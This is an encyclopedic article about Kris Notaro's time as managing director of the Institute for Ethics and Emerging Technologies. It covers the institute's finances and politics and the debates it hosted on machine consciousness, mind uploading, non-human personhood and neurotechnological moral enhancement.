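# Kris Notaro and the IEET on consciousness, brain technologies and artificial intelligence

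## Who Kris Notaro is and what the IEET does

Kris Notaro was managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small nonprofit think tank in the United States, from early October 2012 to May 2015. In September 2015 he became an Affiliate Scholar, a title the institute gives to outside writers and researchers whose work it promotes. The IEET studies the ethics and politics of new technologies, especially those that might change human bodies and minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded it in 2004, and Hughes is still its executive director.

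When the IEET (2015) announced Notaro's new title, it gave his "academic concentration" as consciousness studies and philosophy of mind. Consciousness studies draws on neuroscience, psychology and philosophy to try to explain subjective experience. Philosophy of mind asks what a mind is and how it relates to a brain. According to the announcement, Notaro related both to "techno-progressive politics", the institute's own political outlook, and closely followed technology that bears on the brain/mind debate. The IEET also announced the appointments of Brian Hanley and Roland Benedikter that day, crediting Hanley with a doctorate in microbiology and Benedikter with several university affiliations. For Notaro, it gave his field and his previous job. His two-sentence biography is thin evidence, but it suggests an organiser and writer more than a working academic.

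Hank Pellissier was managing director both before and after Notaro. The IEET (2015) was already naming Pellissier as managing director by 17 June 2015, so the post could have been vacant for a few weeks at most. Pellissier resigned the following spring, and on 12 April 2016 the IEET (2016) announced that Steven Umbrello would succeed him. Umbrello was a former assistant managing director and had joined the institute's Advisory Board only the previous summer. The IEET's leadership page still lists him as managing director, and the only others on it are Hughes and the chief technology officer, Marcelo Rinesi.

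### Running a think tank on very little money

In a letter to supporters that the IEET (2016) published in November of that year, Hughes described an organisation "scraping by" on a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year. Tax records support this account. *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc*, an entry in ProPublica's database of American nonprofits, shows that the institute filed only the short "postcard" form from 2012 to 2019, a period that includes all of Notaro's term. The form is open to groups with gross receipts under $50,000 a year. In 2011, the last year before that period with full figures, the IEET took in $46,685, nearly all of it in donations, and its total spending was $36,496, roughly the cost of one modestly paid employee.

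The filings don't show whether the institute paid Notaro, because the postcard form carries no financial detail. Umbrello received no pay in 2020, $12,572 in 2021, and $24,345 in 2024, when revenue had jumped to $614,974. Notaro probably earned no more than Umbrello did, because the institute was far poorer in his time. Hughes draws no pay in any of the filings that list salaries, and has a full career as an administrator at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

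So the managing director had to run a think tank mostly on other people's goodwill. The clearest trace of Notaro doing this is a 2013 appeal for interns and contributors, the IEET's *Call for Contributions*, which directed anyone interested to him. The work on offer was broad:

- interviewing experts on futurist topics, with the byline going to the interviewer
- writing articles from the institute's long list of subjects
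- marketing the institute on social media
- writing for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the IEET's peer-reviewed journal, and reviewing other people's submissions to it
- expanding a "Technoprogressive Wiki"

Inviting newcomers to review papers for an academic journal is unusual, and it gives some idea of how few hands there were.

The post also involved editorial work. When Umbrello took over, the IEET told its members to email articles to him directly, "as per usual business", which implies that sending articles to the managing director was already routine. The announcement came eleven months after Notaro left, so the routine may not date from his time, but the 2013 call shows him recruiting writers. It is reasonable to think of him as something close to the website's commissioning editor. Neither document shows what he accepted or turned down, or on what grounds.

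Raising money was also part of the job, at least by the time Pellissier returned. In May 2015 the IEET set up an Advisory Board open only to people who gave $100 or more a year. Members could suggest speakers, donors and bloggers, and propose new Fellows and Affiliate Scholars. In return they got a place on the internal mailing list, two free tickets to parties and fundraisers, and an ebook. Seventeen people had joined by mid-June, and the institute wanted fifteen more. At the minimum rate, all thirty-two would have brought in $3,200 a year, about a fifteenth of the institute's 2011 revenue.

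### Five programmes

None of this stopped the institute from taking on five large subjects at once. Hughes listed them in his 2016 letter:

1. The Longevity Dividend programme argued that slowing ageing would bring health and economic gains to whole societies, and that governments should therefore pay for the research.
2. The rights programme held that rights should belong to persons, whatever their species, and defended people's use of technology in matters such as reproduction and disability.
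3. The popular culture programme pressed novelists and film-makers to move past stories in which technology is simply a menace.
4. The catastrophic risk programme dealt with threats that could kill a large part of humanity, and with technology both as a source of such threats and as a defence against them.
5. The Cyborg Buddha project looked at what devices and drugs that act on the brain might do to moral behaviour and spiritual life.

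Notaro's field relates most directly to the second and the fifth. If rights belong to persons and not to humans as such, someone has to work out which beings have the relevant kind of mind.

Hughes later thought the list had been a mistake. In an IEET letter, he wrote that it suited an organisation with a budget of several million dollars, and added, "By trying to do too much, we did everything a little less well." He proposed to give up the five programmes as the main focus and promote technoprogressivism itself.

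### Transhumanism, technoprogressivism and their opponents

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reported a survey of the institute's readers in which those who supported transhumanism also tended to support cognitive enhancement, radically longer lives, parents' choice of their children's genes, and uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer.

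The definition doesn't settle who pays for these technologies, who checks that they are safe, or what happens to people who cannot afford them. Libertarian transhumanists, unlike technoprogressives, would leave such matters largely to individuals and markets. Hughes recalled in 2016 that the IEET began as an attempt at a left-of-centre policy institute, working in tandem with the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's main membership body. It brought together transhumanists who could at least agree that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods. The founders kept the word "transhumanism" out of the name so that sympathetic outsiders could join without taking on the movement's stigma or its feuds.

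The critic Dale Carrico gave the fullest early statement of the technoprogressive position in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005). He held that technological development can be democratic, sustainable and liberating so long as accountable authorities regulate it and everyone affected shares its costs, risks and benefits fairly. He did not count technical advances as progress if they left the distribution of those costs and benefits as unjust as before. He also held that political reform falls short without new technology, because it lacks the means to deliver what it promises.

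He contrasted this with bioconservatism, which is sceptical of new technology and especially opposed to the genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings. Bioconservatives can come from the religious right or the deep-green left, but they share an appeal to "the natural" as a moral standard. Carrico also opposed technology enthusiasts who believe in unregulated markets, and his best argument is that they resemble bioconservatives. Bioconservatives treat the existing human body as natural and therefore off limits, and the enthusiasts treat the existing market order the same way. Both groups use nature to protect whoever already holds power and to cut short the public argument over who gains and who loses.

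Carrico attached a demanding political programme to the definition: a guaranteed basic income for everyone, universal public health care with an added grant for voluntary changes to one's own body, and a democratic world federation. He wanted informed consent to decide who may change what about themselves, and he deliberately set the bar low. A person's choice should count if others can recognise it as informed and free, even when it results in a trait most people would not pick. His examples were valuing deafness and mild autism. A higher bar, such as requiring that choices be the best ones for the chooser, would push everyone towards the same body and the same mind. One worry is that a low bar lets desperate people "consent" to almost anything. Carrico's answer is basic income and free health care, because people who can afford to refuse can consent freely.

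The institute's current wording is milder and does not mention world government. The IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* describes technology as liberating when democratic and transparent regulation makes it safe and effective, and everyone then has fair access to it.

The people who took up the label had also moved somewhat away from Carrico's views by the time Notaro was managing director. More than 400 readers answered the IEET's 2013 survey, which let them choose more than one political label, and 48% called themselves technoprogressive. Among the technoprogressives, 69% chose at least one label from the liberal or social democratic group and 34% chose one from the radical left. Another 14% chose one from the libertarian right, which surprised Hughes because the word had begun as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. Only 46% supported world federalism, one of Carrico's three demands.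 And 73% said they would have their minds copied to computers if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person, although Carrico had listed mind uploading among the imaginary gadgets that excite free-market futurists.

The respondents were readers who chose to fill in a form on a website, and 91% of the technoprogressives among them were men, so they should not be treated as a sample of any wider group. Their answers do show that Notaro's audience was highly educated, secular, mostly on the left, and much keener on transhumanism than the dictionary definition of "technoprogressive" requires. The IEET's *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* found the group somewhat further left than before, with fewer members describing themselves as liberals or Democrats.

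### Whose views appeared on the website

The IEET had a mixed audience and recruited contributors by open call, so its website never presented a single view, and the people running it didn't want it to. Three years before Notaro took over, Mike Treder wrote in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* (2009) that the institute's job was to promote a set of principles for guiding technology. He ruled out championing any single picture of the future or promising that a particular invention would arrive.

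Treder's example was a reader poll whose results he misread. He had been pleased that only 6% of respondents seemed to think a technological singularity, an abrupt break in history caused by runaway machine intelligence, was certain before the middle of the century. A reader then pointed out that the software reported how much agreement each statement drew relative to the others, not the share of people who agreed with it. A statement that most readers accepted could therefore show a small percentage if they also accepted many others. Treder posted a correction. The mistake doesn't affect his point about principles, but the poll could no longer support his claim that readers shared his scepticism, and the IEET's less formal polls deserve some caution for the same reason.

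In July 2013, nine months into Notaro's term, Hughes, the executive director, wrote that the institute was still "trying to craft" a technoprogressive stance on very rapid technological change, and he invited readers to help. If he did not think the IEET had a settled view on so central a matter, a contributor's essay can hardly have supplied one. Hughes later described the approach to building the community as "inclusive and additive", with little expected of the people whose work the institute promoted. Fellows and Affiliate Scholars supported its general mission but disagreed about much else, and some did not consider themselves transhumanists.

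This openness had limits. The institute supported democratic government, public goods, safety regulation and fair access, and an editor who picks articles for a site with those commitments will shape what readers find there. Outsiders could understandably see its contributors as a bloc. Wesley J. Smith, a conservative lawyer and a persistent critic, took one IEET poll, in which most readers came out as atheist or agnostic, as evidence that transhumanism is itself a religion. But neither a poll of readers nor a contributor's essay is a creed, and the essays often contradicted one another. Notaro may well have edited any given article from 2012 to 2015, but the opinions in it belong to whoever signed it.

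## Consciousness, machine minds and who counts as a person

The only readily available source on Notaro's own thinking about consciousness is the IEET's short description of his interests, which contains no thesis. Other people around the institute wrote and spoke about the subject, usually in connection with practical questions, such as whether a person could survive as a computer program or whether an ape, or one day a machine, should have a person's rights. Both questions are hard to answer without taking some position on what a mind is.

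### Intelligence and experience

George Dvorsky, a futurist who founded and chaired the IEET's programme on non-human persons, complained in 2010 that machine consciousness was neglected and that people kept conflating it with artificial intelligence. He was speaking to Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, in a talk titled *When the Turing Test Is Not Enough*. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. A machine that fools the judge has shown that it can converse like a person, but not that it feels anything.

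Intelligence and the capacity to feel can exist separately. Hardly anybody thinks a calculator has feelings, though it does arithmetic faster than anyone alive, while a newborn baby can certainly feel pain before it can do any arithmetic. How we should treat a machine depends mostly on whether it can feel. If it can suffer, then experimenting on it or switching it off might wrong it, even if it has very little intelligence.

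Dvorsky described machine consciousness as the branch of AI research concerned with cognition and subjective awareness, and said it focused on the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies experience. Those correlates are a reasonable place to start, but finding them wouldn't be enough to tell whether a machine is conscious. If neuroscientists found that a certain rhythm of firing always accompanies the experience of seeing red, they still wouldn't know whether the experience depends on the neurons or on the rhythm, and a computer could reproduce only the rhythm.

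The philosopher David Chalmers named the underlying problem the "hard problem" of consciousness. Kuhn's *Virtual Immortality* quotes him asking, "Why does it feel like something inside?" Neuroscience can explain how a brain tells red from green, remembers the difference and reports it, but this doesn't seem to explain why seeing red feels like anything to the person who sees it. Chalmers doubts that neuroscience alone ever will. Some philosophers, most famously Daniel Dennett, have replied that once science has explained how we distinguish, remember and report things, there is nothing left to explain.

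Functionalism is the theory most favourable to conscious machines. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by bodily damage and in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Neurons play this role in humans, and if silicon chips played it in a robot, the robot would be in pain. But functionalism still faces the hard problem, because one can apparently imagine a system in which something plays the whole role and nothing hurts.

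Many people who aren't functionalists accept a weaker claim, that different types of physical system can have conscious states. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this "substrate flexibility" in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) and reports that most scientists and philosophers of mind accept some version of it. Transhumanist writers can move too quickly from "a mind need not be made of neurons" to "this program would be a mind". Someone can believe that creatures with silicon biology might be conscious and still doubt that any program on an ordinary computer would be.

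### Would the upload be you?

Uploading a mind raises the questions of whether the resulting program would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. The philosopher Walker (2011) separated these questions in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishing objections about the substrate, the computer that the upload would run on, from objections about personal identity. He argued that the identity objections are no more and no less challenging than the puzzles about bodily transfer that philosophers have long discussed. The paper appeared in the IEET's *Journal of Evolution and Technology* eleven months before Notaro became managing director.

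John Locke's seventeenth-century story of a prince and a cobbler shows how such a comparison works. The prince's soul, with all his memories, enters the cobbler's body. Locke thought that the person who wakes up is the prince, even though the neighbours see the cobbler. If the prince instead wakes up in a computer, with the same memories and character, we can assume for the sake of argument that a computer can have experiences. A computer is a stranger body than the cobbler's, but whether it can support a mind is the substrate question, and we have already assumed that it can. Readers should therefore reach the same conclusion about the prince's identity in both cases.

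Even if uploading is no more puzzling than the prince's case, that doesn't settle whether the prince survived. A reader who thinks that people are living animals, and that the prince therefore died when his own body did, should also conclude that uploading kills.

The comparison is also weakest where most people's doubts begin. In Locke's story something moves from one body to the other, whereas in uploading a machine scans a brain and another machine builds a working model from the data. If the scan is harmless, the patient goes home, and there is now a program that remembers being the patient. The patient and the program are two different individuals, since they can have different experiences at the same time, so they can't both be identical to the person who was scanned. Most people would say that the one who went home is the original and the program is a copy. Destroying the brain during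 the scan would leave only the program, but it is hard to see how that could turn the copy into the original.

Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist and philosopher at Millsaps College in Mississippi, pressed this objection. In the abstract reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *Mind Uploading at the International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, he allows that the technology may be feasible but denies that it would "transfer" a mind or preserve personal identity. He argues that transhumanists are inconsistent because they are materialists, who think the mind is entirely physical, yet they talk as if a mind could leave a brain and settle in a computer, as a soul would. The New Atlantis, a journal hostile to transhumanism, reported his case under the heading "Why Uploading is Impossible". That overstates his case, because he disputes what the procedure would achieve and leaves open that engineers could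 carry it out.

The objection doesn't really defeat Walker's argument, because the literature on bodily transfer already includes copying. In Derek Parfit's best-known case, a machine scans a traveller on Earth, destroys the body and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. In a later version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive. Every difficulty that uploading raises about copies and originals also arises in Parfit's case, even though both bodies are biological. So the parity claim holds, provided that uploading is compared with Parfit's traveller and not with Locke's prince.

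Parfit concluded from such cases that strict identity isn't what people have reason to care about, and that a replica with the right memories, intentions and character gives them about as much as ordinary survival does. Walker also wrote about what matters in personal identity. Philosophers distinguish types from tokens, which are particular objects. Two printed copies of *Emma* are two tokens of a single type. A faithful upload would preserve the type, the pattern that makes someone recognisably that person, even if the particular individual ended with the brain. That might satisfy an author who mainly wants her unfinished novel completed as she would have completed it, but probably not someone who is afraid of dying, and that fear is a large part of why people want uploading.

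Most technoprogressives in Hughes's 2013 survey of IEET readers accepted uploading as a last resort, but the question assumed that the copy would be conscious and would be a continuation of the person, both of which are in dispute. Their answers show that they wanted to go on living, but not whether they had considered Hopkins's objection and rejected it.

Buddhism offers a different approach to the identity puzzle, one that interests Hughes. Closer To Truth's *James Hughes on AI Consciousness, Buddhism, Posthuman Futures* is an interview with him connected with MindFest 2025, a two-day event on sentience, autonomy and human-AI interaction. According to the traditional Buddhist doctrine of no-self, a person is a changing stream of physical and mental events with no permanent owner, so there is no self to transfer. Asking whether an upload is the same person is like asking whether a woman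 of sixty is the girl she was at ten, and the answer depends on how closely the later stage follows from the earlier one. The doctrine makes the copying problem much less troubling, but it also weakens the motive for uploading, because there is no self to make immortal. It doesn't settle whether a stream of events in a computer would include any experience.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, challenged the philosophical assumptions behind "digital immortality" for the uploaded self. The idea plainly assumes that a good enough simulation of a mind would be a mind. Simulations often lack the thing they simulate, as a computer model of a storm produces no rain. But a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, and a simulated calculation gives a real answer. Functionalists think that a simulated mind would likewise be a real one. Their opponents, of whom John Searle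 was the best known, think that consciousness depends on what brains physically do, so a simulation alone would not produce it. Walker's parity argument can't help settle this, because every traveller in the bodily transfer stories arrives in an ordinary conscious body.

### From minds to persons

If a being's moral standing depends on having a certain kind of mind, the question already applies to apes, dolphins and elephants, which have rich minds. Dvorsky (2012) described a grassroots movement of scientists, philosophers, ethicists and legal experts who held that some animals are persons and deserve human-like legal protection. For the article, published about a month into Notaro's term, Dvorsky interviewed Lori Marino, a neuroscientist at Emory University and science director of the Nonhuman Rights Project. That group is separate from the IEET and goes to court on behalf of animals.

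"Person" has two meanings in this debate. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights, and this has included companies for centuries, although nobody thinks they have feelings. A moral person is a being whose own characteristics give it a special claim on others. The characteristics usually proposed are self-awareness, reasoning and a sense of one's own past and future. The campaigners wanted to use evidence that a being was a moral person to win it legal personhood.

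The IEET organised the conference Personhood Beyond the Human with Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics and two other Yale groups, one on animal ethics and one on technology and ethics. It took place at Yale from 6 to 8 December 2013, while Notaro was managing director. Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, opened it with a talk that the IEET recorded as "Who is a person? A Non-Speciesist Answer." Singer calls people speciesist if they give a being's interests less weight merely because it belongs to another species. He has long held that the capacity to suffer is enough to make a being's interests count. He keeps the word "person" for beings that are rational and aware of themselves over time, so on his account a mouse matters morally but is not a person.

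The other keynote speaker was Steven Wise, the lawyer who led the Nonhuman Rights Project. IEET's *Personhood Beyond the Human* (2013) credits him with thirty years of animal protection law and four books, including one about the trial that he believed led to the end of human slavery. His interest in slavery fits the legal strategy, because the law once treated enslaved people as property, and a court could recognise one of them as a person. Before the conference, its organisers announced on Gizmodo that Wise's group was about to name a captive chimpanzee as a plaintiff, in a case they expected to be historic. By the time the IEET reported on the event, the group had already failed in its first attempt to win human-equivalent protection for several chimpanzees. The IEET called the group the hit of the conference and said it expected a long struggle.

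Opponents of animal personhood often argue that rights go together with duties, and that a chimpanzee can't have duties. But infants have rights even though they can't have duties. Infants are also a problem for Singer's criteria, since a newborn is no more rational or self-aware than many animals. Campaigners can avoid this problem by treating self-awareness as only one way to qualify for personhood. They then have to explain what else qualifies, and they set out to avoid using "being human" as a criterion.

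Robots appear to have been a secondary interest at the Yale conference. *Yale to host conference on non-human personhood*, a preview on the bioethics news site BioEdge, described a meeting of animal rights activists with "fans of human enhancement who are interested in the rights of robots and aliens." Both groups need the principle that species doesn't determine who counts as a person, and a court that accepted it for a chimpanzee would have one less reason to refuse a robot. But BioEdge expected the event to focus on animals, and Wise's subject was their legal personhood. On this evidence, the conference is better described as an animal rights meeting with transhumanist organisers than as an early forum on AI.

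### Why machines are the harder case

The evidence for animal minds doesn't apply to machines. A chimpanzee that screams when hurt has a nervous system much like a human one, inherited from the same ancestors, so it would be strange if the scream meant pain in one species and nothing in the other. A computer has no such ancestry, so the main evidence is its behaviour. That is poor evidence when the machine has learned from human examples, because a chatbot trained on millions of human descriptions of pain will describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any.

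Schwitzgebel's *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* asks the reader to imagine meeting a radically different species, perhaps with a silicon-based biology. It considers three arguments about whether such beings are conscious and rejects two of them. These aliens would at least have developed their behaviour without copying ours, so if they talked about their inner lives, they would presumably have their own reason for doing so. A chatbot's talk about an inner life can be explained much more simply as copying the way people talk.

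A proven theory of consciousness would settle the matter, but the leading theories disagree about computers. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, and an engineer could in principle build a computer that does the same. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system. Its proponents conclude that an ordinary digital computer has practically no consciousness, whatever program it runs. If they are right, a perfect upload on such a machine would remember its childhood, insist that it had survived and ask for its rights, but it would have practically no consciousness.

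## Changing the brain: enhancement, virtue and mental freedom

Someone who takes a drug to concentrate, or has an electrode put in her brain, is plainly conscious, so the doubts about chatbots and uploads don't apply to her. The questions in her case are whether the change does her good and who gets to decide. Philosophers call the study of such questions neuroethics.

No text by Notaro on neuroethics, cognitive enhancement or brain technologies is readily available. Hughes wrote about all three, and the institute's website ran a three-part article by him from 16 to 18 October 2012, within weeks of Notaro becoming managing director. Notaro may have had no part in it, since the email address given in the last instalment for requesting the bibliography appears to be that of Notaro's predecessor, Hank Pellissier.

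### The Cyborg Buddha project

The article grew out of an interest that was already behind the Cyborg Buddha project, which Hughes recalled starting in 2005 with George Dvorsky and Mike LaTorra in his 2016 letter to IEET supporters. According to *Cyborg Buddha*, a profile of Hughes in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, the project aimed to promote discussion of how neuroscience and brain technologies would affect happiness, spirituality, moral behaviour and "cognitive liberty", a person's freedom to control her own mind.

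In 2012 the institute co-sponsored the Moral Brain meeting at New York University. It brought together neuroscientists who study moral judgement and philosophers debating moral enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to make people behave better. When Hughes proposed in 2016 to drop the five programmes as the main focus, he noted that reader surveys had never shown much enthusiasm for this one. His article is therefore better evidence of his own interests than of his readers'.

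### Hughes's case for engineering virtue

In *Using Neurotechnologies to Develop Virtues*, Hughes (2012) began with a paper in which the philosopher Andrew Fenton argued that a Buddhist could take methylphenidate (Ritalin) as an aid to mindfulness. Mahayana Buddhism, one of the religion's main branches, accepts "skillful means", methods that help people towards enlightenment even if they have no value in themselves. Fenton thought a drug might be one of them. Hughes wanted to extend the argument from attention to happiness and virtue. A version of the article appeared the next year under the same title in the journal *Accountability in Research* (Hughes, 2013).

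In Hughes's reading of Buddhism, everyone needs to cultivate virtue except enlightened people, who have no cravings left to resist and act purely for the good of all beings. He took a traditional list of ten "perfections", including generosity, patience, honesty and equanimity, and looked for the genes, brain chemicals and brain structures that might affect each one.

He first set out to show that virtues depend partly on biology. In *Buddhism and Cognitive Enhancement*, the third part of the article, Hughes (2012) collected the evidence on self-control, patience, persistence and wisdom. Researchers had made male meadow voles, which are normally promiscuous, favour a single partner by increasing the activity of a vasopressin receptor gene in their brains. Vasopressin is a hormone that helps tie the memory of sexual pleasure to a particular partner. Doctors had reduced reoffending among sex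 offenders by suppressing their testosterone. In twin studies, genes accounted for about half of the variation in intelligence and in vulnerability to anxiety disorders.

The work on testosterone is the most relevant to the argument, because doctors changed people's chemistry and their behaviour changed. The twin studies offer much less support, because heritability measures how far differences between people in a population are associated with differences in their genes. It can't be used to predict whether a drug could change a trait. For example, no pill makes adults taller, although height is more heritable than any virtue on the list.

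Later research has also weakened some of the science behind Hughes's proposals. He relied on research suggesting that self-control uses up the brain's glucose, so that a better glucose supply would strengthen self-control. In 2016, twenty-three laboratories jointly tested the underlying idea that using self-control depletes it, and found an effect close to zero. Hughes also supposed that altering half a dozen of the most potent intelligence genes would have a dramatic effect. Geneticists have since linked intelligence to hundreds of common variants, if not more, each with a tiny effect. Brain chemistry does affect behavior, but Hughes had fewer usable targets than his list suggests.

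The second step came from the philosopher Barbro Fröding, who had concluded that a fully virtuous life is biologically impossible for most people. Hughes saw a parallel in the Buddhist teaching that people are born with unequal propensities to wisdom and that very few reach enlightenment. A weaker premise would have been enough for his argument. People who find patience much harder than others do, and would like to find it easier, already have a reason to want help.

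Hughes, again with Fröding, concluded from this that using enhancement would be morally desirable if it were safe and voluntary and could make up for these shortcomings. An opponent could accept the whole argument and still think that no existing drug is safe and that no real society would keep enhancement voluntary.

### Unstable character and borrowed virtue

Hughes himself took up two objections. One comes from "situationist" psychologists, who doubt that people have stable moral character. In a well-known 1973 experiment, seminary students came across a man slumped in a doorway. Most of those with time to spare stopped to help, but only one in ten of those in a great hurry did. If circumstances matter that much, there may be no trait of compassion for a drug to strengthen.

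Hughes replied that the project doesn't need one. Compassion works through brain chemistry, whatever sets it off on a given day, so a drug could still increase it. Even someone who was compassionate only while taking the drug would be better off than before, much as a diabetic is better off with insulin.

That answers the objection as he put it, but the seminary experiment also suggests a simpler remedy, giving people more time. And insulin has one well-understood function, whereas a feeling can lead to good or bad conduct depending on where it is directed. Hughes (2012) had made this point himself a week earlier in *Morality in a Pill?*, warning that a stronger sense of fairness can turn into hostility to immigrants or people on welfare as easily as to the rich, and that each virtue needs the others, and wisdom, to keep it in check. A drug that boosted a single virtue could therefore make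 someone morally worse.

The other objection is that virtue from a drug would be inauthentic, and Hughes addressed three versions of it. Some people mean that drugs are unnatural. He answered that taking peyote is no less natural for human beings than sitting in silence for hours. Others mean that a drugged person is not her true self. He replied, drawing on the doctrine of no-self, that if nobody has a fixed inner essence, the medicated person can't be untrue to hers. Still others mean that the effects of a drug wear off while those of practice endure. Hughes largely agreed, and said that for now drugs might serve only to speed up a programme of self-reform or to prevent backsliding in hard times.

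The appeal to no-self proves too much. If a government secretly drugged its citizens into contentment, they would have no essence to betray either, yet something would be badly wrong. Hughes could rightly reply that the wrong is the lack of consent, but then we can't use no-self to decide which changes to a mind are acceptable.

### "What is a drug or a neurological implant if not a dependency?"

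Two readers responded on the IEET website within a day or so of the first instalment. The first, who seems to have posted as "dwom", thought Hughes had misunderstood what meditation is for. Peyote, this reader argued, gives people brief insights that seldom last unless they are followed by practice. Meditation gradually makes a new understanding habitual, so the practice is a large part of the goal, not just a slow way of reaching it. When the drug wears off or the implant fails, the user has to start again because she never developed the quality herself.

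This reader also used Buddhist teaching to argue against the proposal. The Four Noble Truths trace dissatisfaction to craving, so a remedy that people come to depend on seems to add to the problem. The reader cited a 2010 dialogue in which the Dalai Lama and the monk Matthieu Ricard discussed oxytocin, a hormone associated with empathy, with the neuroscientist Tania Singer. By the reader's account, both men worried about what regular doses would do to a person over time.

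Hughes had already granted that drugs might be no more than an adjunct to practice, and in the third part he called them temporary "training wheels". He was more cautious still in *Morality in a Pill?*, where he denied that he was offering a pill for morality and said that a good life also takes moral education and a supportive community. In his example, a married couple make their vows in public and wear rings, and might afterwards change their brains to weaken the impulse to infidelity, to supplement those commitments rather than replace them.

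He and his critic disagree mainly because he also predicted that permanent genetic changes and implanted devices would eventually work faster and more reliably than religious practice, and might become the principal means of self-transformation. Longer-lasting technology would address the worry that drugs wear off, but not the claim that practice is part of virtue itself. Someone who has spent years learning to notice her anger and let it pass understands something about anger that she wouldn't learn from a device that prevented it.

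Hughes has the stronger argument about how enhancement affects other people. A child whose father no longer hits him has no reason to mind whether the father changed through meditation or medication. Hughes therefore has a good case for enhancement as a way to reduce harm, but a much weaker one for enhancement as a route to enlightenment.

He also has a partial answer on dependency, which is that needing something differs from craving it. A person who needs glasses, for example, doesn't crave them. Buddhists who keep the precept against intoxicants usually explain that intoxication causes heedlessness, which a drug for attention is meant to reduce. But several of the drugs he had in mind act on the brain's reward system, where need and craving are hard to separate. Hughes acknowledged a growing risk of "addiction and stasis", including "wireheading", the direct stimulation of pleasure in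 the brain. His remedy was the Buddhist ideal of an engaged and compassionate happiness, but to follow it people would need the self-control to resist temptation, which the technology was supposed to supply.

The second reader, apparently "CygnusX1", was more open to drugs but suggested a milder aid, smart glasses that remind the wearer to be mindful and calm her in stressful moments. The suggestion is good because the wearer still practises mindfulness herself. She might come to rely on the reminders, but she can take the glasses off.

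Tormen (2023) compares Buddhism with transhumanism, finds Buddhism open to enhancement, and sees common ground between the two in utilitarianism, the view that people should act to produce the most well-being. That helps Hughes's case about reducing harm, but it won't persuade a reader who thinks that how people reach a result matters as well as the result itself.

### A right to one's own mind

The requirement that enhancement be voluntary rests on the principle of cognitive liberty, that competent adults have a right to control their own minds. Under this principle, the state may not forbid a woman to take modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, and her employer may not make her take it. In the third part of his article, Hughes cited a 2008 piece in *Nature* by Henry Greely and colleagues as an argument for deregulating such drugs because they are so safe. He overstated their position.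 They wanted competent adults to be free to use the drugs, but they also asked for research into the risks and for protection against coercion and unfairness.

Libertarian transhumanists also accept cognitive liberty, and Hughes discussed their version in Futures Podcast's *Moral Enhancement Technologies w/ James Hughes* (2022). Technoprogressives add their usual conditions of safety and fair access, which matter because a right to choose is easy to undermine without them.

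Coercion is the most obvious threat. Hughes warned that governments would be able to "fix" dissidents, sexual minorities and heretics far more effectively than the Inquisition or Soviet psychiatry did. Even without a tyrant, somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. Hughes drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who identifies five basic moral intuitions: avoid harm, don't cheat, defer to authority, favour your own group, and keep sacred things pure. Hughes thought that liberals give priority to the first two. A liberal might therefore want a drug that dulls disgust at foreigners, while a conservative might want one that strengthens obedience. Both can have their way as long as adults choose only for themselves, but the disagreement becomes political once parents, courts or schools choose for other people.

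Hughes himself asked why, if drivers have a duty not to drink because alcohol impairs attention, people who operate deadly machinery don't have a duty to take Adderall or Provigil (a brand of modafinil). One answer is that taking a stimulant exposes the body to side effects, while staying sober does not. Still, the freedom to take such drugs could quickly become an obligation. A hospital that found its surgeons made fewer mistakes on modafinil would be under pressure to require it. No one would physically force surgeons to take the drug, but those who declined could lose their jobs.

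Unequal access adds to that pressure. If a drug raises exam scores and only some families can afford it, children from the other families lose places. Subsidies could make the drug affordable for everyone, but then nobody would gain a place and everyone would bear the side effects. Subsidies make more sense for abilities that are useful whatever other people have, such as patience with one's children.

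Privacy has become a more practical concern since 2012, because companies now sell headsets that record brain activity. In Chile, a user took the manufacturer Emotiv to court over his data, and in 2023 the country's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete it. But laws that protect only brain data may miss much of the danger. The World Economic Forum (2026) points out that sensitive conclusions about mental states can be drawn from many other sources, and favours rules based on a technology's effects. A phone that detects depression from its owner's voice and sleep intrudes on her mind about as much as a headset would.

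### Later proposals

On 1 July 2025 the IEET announced a white paper, *Neural Nexus: The Philosophy and Governance of Neurotechnology*. The title does not indicate what the institute recommended.

A more specific programme comes from the French Transhumanist Association. IEET's *Proactive Neuro-Rights*, the association's contribution to a policy project, starts from the complaint that most work on "neuro-rights" only defends people against abuse of their brain data. The association wants citizens to have a right to use brain technology for their own benefit, and makes five proposals:

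1. Doctors should oversee consumer devices that record brain waves or stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses.
2. Medical support networks should be available to people who take very small doses of psychedelics such as LSD.
3. Doctors should supervise the use of modafinil, Ritalin and similar drugs for concentration.
4. Researchers should continue to look for drugs that treat anger, violence and sexual predation.
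5. Governments should open up research on genetic cognitive enhancement and officially admit that it will one day be possible.

The association also calls for public research, fair access and data confidentiality. To protect consent, it wants people to have time to reflect and a right to withdraw. For the same reason, it wants a ban on making jobs or services depend on using the technology, which would protect the surgeon who declines modafinil.

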